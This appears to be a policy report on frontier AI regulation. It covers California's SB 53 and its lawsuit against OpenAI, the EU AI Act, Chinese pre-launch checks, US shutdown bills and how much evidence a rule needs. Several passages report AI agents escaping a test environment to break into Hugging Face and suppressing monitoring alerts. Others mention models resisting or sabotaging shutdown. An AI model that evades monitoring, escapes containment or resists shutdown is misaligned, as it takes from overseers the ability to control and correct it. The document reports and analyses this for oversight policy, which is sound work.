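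OpenAI has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company on 16 November. The figure comes from OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit, and the events may range from trivial to serious. Even so, the state appears to have learned of them through an investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

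The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. SB 53's deadlines run from the moment a company discovers an incident, but as Mondaq notes, the law doesn't define "discover". A company that watches its agents closely will have more incidents to report than one that doesn't. A reporting duty therefore works properly only alongside a duty to monitor, which is itself a rule about how a company runs its tests.

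The lawsuit is the year's most important enforcement action against a frontier developer, but the first laws cited in the complaint cover unfair competition and public nuisance, and both are much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

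### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Critics of disclosure rules expect companies to produce boilerplate that satisfies lawyers and tells readers nothing. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI wrote one framework for the regulator and did its actual assessments under another, which, if true, gives that worry some support. But the Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both documents. One company's record can't show what the others did. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trust but Verify*, their Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, that the choices California makes now will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Since 2026, a company that ignores its own safety policy may be breaking the law as well as a promise.

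A related objection is that outsiders can't judge what they read. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, argues this about transparency in general, because many of the important details are confidential, often for good reason, and understanding them takes expertise. A published description of how a company protects its parameters doesn't show that the protection works, and publishing the full details would help thieves. Disclosure can tell the public what a company claims, but someone with access has to check whether it is true. California adopted this approach in September, when Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification and a state register of AI auditors.

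Showing that disclosure has changed conduct is harder. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does, while the most ambitious bills failed. If a law copies existing practice, compliance proves very little about its effect. The fairest test would be to look for a practice that a developer wanted to abandon but kept because of SB 53, or one that a developer lagging behind its peers adopted because of it. The published frameworks alone don't show either.

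Bonta's lawsuit gives some support to the theory that documents discipline companies. Much of his case compares OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with what happened. But the complaint also uses findings that the company disclosed voluntarily. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Where the law leaves a choice, lawyers for the next company to make such a discovery will probably advise it to publish less. Casper and colleagues would take this as an argument for compulsory disclosure, and it is a good one, but only if the rules cover the kind of finding that OpenAI volunteered.

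On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that go well past disclosure. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing through training and deployment, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Opponents of SB 53 can fairly point out that a transparency law turned into something much stricter within a year. Casper and colleagues anticipated this complaint, writing that if disclosure rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. In California, the information that persuaded Newsom came mostly from the break-ins, and there is little sign that SB 53's reports influenced him much.

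## The case for binding safety duties before release

Newsom's November recommendations would move California from requiring developers to describe their safety work to requiring them to meet a standard. The argument for this change is that some of the harms a foundation model could cause are irreversible, that the developer would bear only part of the damage, and that a check after release comes too late to prevent it. The state should therefore require safety work before release.

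### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody can recall an engineered virus or a set of published model parameters, whereas a hospital that finds an error in its discharge software can correct the next patient's sheet. Critics are right that AI has not yet caused harm on that scale. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed. But a clean record can mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger disaster.

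A developer can have too little reason to pay for safety when an accident could cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and each year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost to everyone is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A safeguard that removed the risk for $30 million a year would leave society $70 million a year better off on average, but the company $20 million worse off. Liability law can't close this gap, because a court can't collect more than the company has. Reputation and conscience surely lead some developers to spend more than this calculation predicts, but a company that is losing ground to a competitor has a reason to spend less.

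Checks after release work well enough against harms that build up slowly, since a regulator has time to notice a pattern of wrong doses or a rise in fraud. They fail when the damage is quick or when copies of the model are out of reach. But a duty that began at release would have missed the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got out during testing. Several of the proposals below therefore also cover development and a company's internal use.

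Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if safety work lowers the risk and someone outside the company can tell whether the company did it properly. Most of the disagreement is about the second condition.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early case for binding safety duties in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. They doubted that the industry would regulate itself adequately, so they proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a supervisor with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models that same year, according to CSIS.

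Binding safety duties before release now have backers in both American parties and in parts of industry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the main House bill, and Anthropic has drafted its own. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

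### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream companies the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless their model is in the Act's top category, models with systemic risk.

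Article 55 also requires developers of models in that top category to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The Act leaves the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs decides in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, tests its model, and promises not to go ahead with development, release or use if the risk exceeds that level. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, normally by the day of release. It also uses outside evaluators,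 unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

Such a duty goes further than disclosure, since the company has to run the tests and act on the results. But the company sets its own limits, as it does under SB 53, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

The Commission can intervene, however. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could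 be fined €600 million, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation.

### What the EU has enforced

So far the Commission has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

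The legal force of these letters is a little unclear. Mondaq calls such requests binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that the AI Office titled its own requests "Simple request for information". Either way, a developer that sends a misleading answer risks a fine.

In November the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

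Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, then urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which seems the more serious weakness. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts and channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It could use them to check a company's claims about training computation or test results, and whether it does will matter more than the size of the first fine.

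### China's check before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer a public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they launch.

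*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical standard, sets the pass marks. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

A state can evidently run this kind of check on a large industry. But the standard's first risk category is content that violates "core socialist values", and a test for unacceptable answers is much easier to write than a test for whether a model could help build a weapon. The measures also exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have applied to an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

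### The FRONTIER Act

The main American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which has been before two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts companies into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
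| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly outside audit; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

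The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. To meet the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. SB 53 has no such standard. The bill's standard will be hard to apply because the verifier would have to compare, for example, faster drug research with a small chance of a disaster, and the bill provides no common unit for the two.

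A verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill does not require the developer to wait for the verifier's agreement before releasing a model. The pressure on developers comes from publication, fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting and access rules, and the Secretary of Commerce's power to stop a model altogether.

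### Three ways to stop a model

Anthropic's draft, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, would impose routine duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. Covered developers would test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review these developers. Smaller companies would be exempt. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's underlying proposal covers a developer of very large models only if it has yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

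The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917, would require much less in advance. A company with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a model that cost over $100 million in computing would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model running and shut it down. Lieu's reason is that powerful systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

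The three proposals differ most in who may halt a model, and when.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ground | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | An incident that has already happened, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown |
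| Developer's protection | A hearing on request; court review once the order is final | The judge must agree first | A petition to the Secretary, then review by an appeals court |

The FRONTIER Act best fits the argument for acting early, because the Secretary can intervene before anyone is hurt. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, five days remain to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Penalties for violating an order can reach $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

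Anthropic's version gives developers more protection but would slow action to protect the public. The company has an obvious interest, because the draft would govern its own models and bar every other federal agency from suspending them. Involving a judge is still a reasonable safeguard against a politically motivated order. The delay would depend on whether the court could act within hours, as courts do with emergency injunctions.

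The Kill Switch Act has the largest fines, up to $20 million a day for defying an order, but the most awkward trigger. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws in a controlled setting. It therefore may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Lawyers could argue that an environment the agents escaped from was not controlled, but a bill about rogue AI shouldn't depend on that argument succeeding. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it appears to exclude developers that only publish parameters for download.

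The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control more clearly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm, but that the bill reserves the power to act for very large events. The Commerce Department would therefore hear about a break-in within 72 hours and could order a new assessment of a very large developer, but it could not stop the model unless it foresaw a catastrophe.

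None of these texts is final, and any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in January will expire. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues.

### Licensing and beyond

Under all three American proposals, a developer may release a model unless someone intervenes. Under a licensing system, the developer must wait for approval. The public bears the risk while a regulator with the power to halt a model is deciding whether to act, while a slow licensing office means that the developer loses sales and users wait.

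A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes close to licensing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to it before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would amount to licensing if the government could refuse models that fail the test.

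Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, proposing to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The first criterion might describe models already in use if read broadly, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the agency interpreted it.

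### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that tests are good enough to justify approving a model. A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the ability exists, but a test that finds nothing may have missed it. Government approval based on a test that found nothing could make everyone less careful. This is a good reason to be wary of licences and pass marks. It is a weaker objection to a rule that developers must test their models, and must hold a model back if the tests find a dangerous ability and no safeguard works.

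The FRONTIER Act's supporters also reply that the bill writes no particular test into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill, argues in a statement carried by Webull that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so the government should license competing verifiers and remove those whose work fails. Competition could improve methods, but verifiers have a reason to be lenient because developers choose and pay them. To limit this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest, requires reports to go to Commerce and the developer at the same time, and provides for a yearly study of whether the verifiers are still independent. Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory in its own law.

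Whether safety rules entrench large firms depends partly on how they are drafted. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. The thresholds support his claim, since a company needs both high revenue and high spending to reach the upper tiers. They may even be too lenient, because a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have only the lowest tier's duties. The objection applies more strongly to licensing, because a six-month wait would hurt a new competitor with one model and no income much more than a company with a dozen products on sale.

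Even people who favour the bill's aims worry about the speed and capacity of regulators. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what one new under secretary at Commerce would have to do: write the requirements for safety frameworks, license and police the verifiers, define which changes to a model count as substantial, review the thresholds, and read the incident reports. The rules for verifiers are due 180 days after the law passes, and very large developers have up to a year from the first licence to hire one. Even if Commerce met every deadline and licensed a verifier on the day the rules came out, the duty to hire one might not bind until 18 months after enactment, and by then the leading models would probably have changed more than once. Policy Gradients, an outlet that supports the bill, replies that private verifiers supply the expertise and Commerce has to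 intervene only in an emergency. That reduces the new office's daily work, but the office must still decide when to intervene, which is the hardest judgement.

Finally, binding duties might lead developers to move abroad or lose ground to competitors who face no such rules. Moving would achieve little under a law like the EU's AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Losing ground is the more realistic concern. Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are catching up quickly with American ones, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. But China has required its own check before launch since 2023, so a binding duty is at least compatible with rapid progress. The comparison is imperfect, because filing a chatbot with regulators probably costs less than proving that a model can't help with a cyberattack.

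The White House finds the race with China the most persuasive of these arguments. It takes the opposite position on restraint from the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Its position has shifted under pressure, however. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, then spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The executive order that followed on 2 June made early government access voluntary. Ten days later, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another model, Fable.

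An administration that opposes binding duties had thus restricted two models by directive. The FRONTIER Act would require such restrictions, at least those based on an imminent catastrophe, to follow a procedure with written findings, time limits and a role for a court. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that no federal official could impose such restrictions any other way. Developers who dislike regulation have some reason to prefer this procedure to improvised directives.

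## How much evidence a binding rule needs

People who want binding safety duties and people who would rather wait both say that rules should rest on evidence, but they rarely say how much evidence a particular rule needs. That depends on how burdensome the rule is, how large the harm would be and how much of it the rule would prevent.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a future model might cause a $50 billion disaster. Suppose also that a substantive rule, such as a duty to hold back any model that fails certain tests, would cost $200 million and prevent 20% of such disasters. These figures are illustrative. If the disaster were otherwise certain, the rule would save $10 billion on average. Its expected savings therefore exceed its $200 million cost only if the probability of disaster is above 2%. A legislator who puts the probability at 1% expects the rule to save $100 million, half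 of what it costs, and should vote against it.

The break-even probability is the cost of the rule divided by the harm it would prevent if the disaster were certain. If a rule cost $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion in harm, a legislator would need to believe the chance of disaster was at least 20% to justify it. It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence for costlier rules. But how much evidence is needed depends on the stakes, and even an expensive rule can be justified by far less than proof that the disaster is likely.

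The legislator could first adopt a disclosure rule that costs $10 million and makes developers report their test results. In this example, the reports contain a warning in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. If 1% of cases are dangerous, then out of 1,000 cases, warnings appear in 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. A case with a warning therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of being dangerous, or about 7.5%. That is well above the 2% threshold, so the legislator should impose the substantive rule only after a warning. This policy gains about $59 million per case on average, or $49 million after subtracting the cost of the disclosure rule.

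If warnings also appear in half of the safe cases, only 8 of the 503 warnings (1.6%) are genuine. A warning would then not change the legislator's vote, so the disclosure rule wastes $10 million. With these numbers, the rule is worth having only if false warnings appear in fewer than about 35% of safe cases.

Legislators also start from different beliefs. The table gives the expected gain or loss, compared with doing nothing, when 10% of safe cases produce a false warning. Under "disclosure first", the legislator imposes the substantive rule only after a warning.

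| Legislator's probability of disaster | Impose the substantive rule now | Require disclosure first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −$180 million | −$14 million |
| 1% | −$100 million | +$49 million |
| 3% | +$100 million | +$206 million |
| 10% | +$800 million | +$756 million |

Starting with disclosure is the best choice for anyone who puts the probability of the danger between about 0.4% and 8%. Two people whose estimates differ twentyfold can therefore agree on what to do first, which may be why researchers who disagree about standards of evidence have endorsed so many of the same reporting measures.

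### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the substantive rule works as well after a warning as it would have before. If half of the disasters instead happen before the legislature can respond, requiring disclosure first is worth only $9 million to the legislator at 1%. It is worth $86 million to the legislator at 3%, but imposing the substantive rule immediately is worth more, at $100 million. A dispute that seems to be about the standard of evidence may therefore be about how fast a government can act. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the duty to hire a verifier might not bind anyone for 18 months.

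Some harms are also permanent, so a country might pay more than $50 billion to avoid a disaster estimated to cost that much. If it would pay $100 billion, the break-even probability falls to 1%. Holding back a model for six months has some value of its own, because the developer can still release it later.

Opponents of early rules can make a similar point about costs. If a rule delays a model that would have brought patients a medical treatment a year sooner, the $200 million has to include what those patients lose, which won't appear in any company's accounts. Rules can also be hard to repeal. If the substantive rule is useful for one year but stays in force for five, at $200 million a year, it costs $1 billion and the break-even probability rises to 10%.

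A more basic objection is that nobody knows the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions" about the risk from artificial general intelligence. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but a legislator only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 2%, and one who votes against the rule is still acting as if it were below.

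### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Bommasani and colleagues studied three industries in which early warnings did not lead to effective rules. One was tobacco, where the evidence was strong by the 1950s. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and companies' own research confirmed the harm. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packets that the product "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on the packet, and the federal rule then overrode tougher state efforts. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

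Energy companies' evidence of harm came from forecasts, not from people already harmed. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that simulations can justify action before harm occurs. They point to the Stern Review for the British government, which estimated that ignoring climate change could cost 5% of GDP a year in the long run, and perhaps 20%, against about 1% for cutting emissions.

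The warnings about the internet were public. A 1976 article described 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and attributed them to the complexity of operating systems. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. The government prosecuted Morris but left the weaknesses in place, and by the time the network had become commercial they were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues are less convincing on the cost, because they write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually" but put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

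The tobacco and oil industries show why the 80% in the illustrative calculation is optimistic. If developers hid half of their warnings, the disclosure rule would be worth about $9 million instead of $49 million. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", which they also find in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, and ask readers to tell them apart, which is surprisingly hard. But similar wording doesn't prove that the 2024 letter was wrong. The tobacco companies had contrary evidence in their own files, and Casper and colleagues don't show that the letter's signatories did.

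A more serious limitation is that all three dangers turned out to be real. These cases can show the harm of ignoring a true warning, but not how often warnings are false, and in the calculation, whether disclosure was worthwhile depended on that rate. The record should also include false warnings, such as the US government's early alarm over encryption. Nobody seems to have counted true and false warnings systematically.

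Bommasani and colleagues add examples of regulation that worked. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968 despite opposition from carmakers. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The belts have since saved an estimated 8,900 lives a year without making cars unaffordable. American pesticide law allows conditional approvals and emergency exemptions, and regulators re-evaluate products as the science changes. This partly answers the worry about rules that nobody can repeal.

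Bommasani and colleagues qualify these comparisons. They don't claim that AI companies share tobacco companies' motives, and they note that many AI developers have published safety frameworks. They also point out that a seat belt protects its wearer, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects takes time to collect, so a government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to harm.

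Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to four problems. Researchers can't yet predict reliably what a new model will do. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Companies compete on speed and bear only part of the harm they cause. Public institutions adapt slowly. Waiting may help with the first problem, as the science improves, but it does little about secrecy or competition. A policy of waiting for evidence therefore needs some way to make companies produce it, such as the fifteen objectives Casper and colleagues proposed.

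Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor helped write the survey, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, so its contributors came from several sides of the argument about regulation. Their collaboration was probably easier because the survey makes no policy recommendations.

The survey also shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It appeared in February 2026 and covers work published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Five months after the survey appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in probably falls short of that definition, but a legislator who had read only the survey would not have expected it.

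Some companies have already had to act without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A trial can partly answer whether the models gave such help.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the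 process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

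AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They pooled the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, so this estimate deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

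So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. As in the illustrative calculation, suppose a legislator thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference, and that a trial finds nothing 95% of the time when there is no effect. The result should lower the legislator's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the alternative was a tripling, its probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

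The models tested are also now old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in August. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes in biology and people are getting better at using them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The study also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

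*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result from the laboratory trial. Novices answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer, with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on a test of practical virology knowledge rose from 0.051 to 0.277. Like the laboratory trial, the study measures marginal risk, since the comparison group could use the internet. A government relying on this study would see a much greater danger than one relying on the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but the computer study may be an earlier sign of where the risk is heading.

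The trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. By then, developers had released newer models. A government that wants this kind of evidence would need to pay for repeated trials, with more participants or easier tasks so that enough people finish.

### What forecasters got wrong

If direct evidence is slow to arrive, legislators may turn to forecasts. Experts have been bad at predicting AI progress, mostly because they underestimated it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two difficult tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the actual score on one of them, a set of mathematics problems, was 50.3%, which the forecasters had considered very unlikely. The forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts did worse than they did.

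A larger tournament followed in 2022, with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, did about equally well overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress, but this time the superforecasters were further off. A legislator therefore can't fix the problem by always relying on the same group.

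Experts have kept raising their expectations of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

Forecasts of the laboratory trial erred in the opposite direction. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI that didn't appear. One trial can't establish a pattern, but forecasters seem to have underestimated how well models do on tests and overestimated what people can do with them. A government that sets its rules by test scores may therefore prepare for harms that arrive later than it expects. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads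 slowly, though the trial is weak evidence about models that can act without relying on a human novice.

Opinion surveys have further problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, found that answers changed substantially with the wording of the question, and that respondents differed so much that many must be wrong. Researchers who had thought more about AI risks also tended to give higher risk estimates. This could mean that they understand the danger better, or that worried people think about it more.

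Rishi Bommasani wants a better way to make such disagreement useful to legislators. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he argues that AI policy has ways to produce rigorous evidence, which comes from transparent and repeatable methods, but no established way to form scientific consensus, the general agreement among experts that develops as evidence accumulates. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists discuss a question at length and, where they can't agree, express their uncertainty on a standard scale of likelihood.

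A scale like that would suit the illustrative calculation, because the legislator only needs to know whether the probability is nearer 0.2% or 10%. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which have an interest in the answer, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Speed may be a greater obstacle. The climate panel has produced six assessments in 37 years, and at that pace an AI panel would be describing models no longer in use.

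## How far tests, audits and company reports can be trusted

Legislators who can't wait years for scientific consensus have to use the evidence that exists now. Developers produce most of it, and outside evaluators often need a developer's permission to produce the rest. Different kinds of evidence are useful for different policy questions.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | How people produce it | Common ways it fails |
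|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Can the model do a certain task at all? | Evaluators set the model tasks and score the results | Faulty scoring, leaked answers, cheating |
| Safeguard test | How hard is it to get round the protections? | Testers attack the model on purpose | Real attackers try other methods, and try more often |
| Trial with people | Does the model help users do something they otherwise couldn't? | Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without it | Few participants, results that arrive late |
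| Usage data | What do people do with the model? | The developer sorts records of use into categories | The developer chooses what to publish and can't see downloaded copies |
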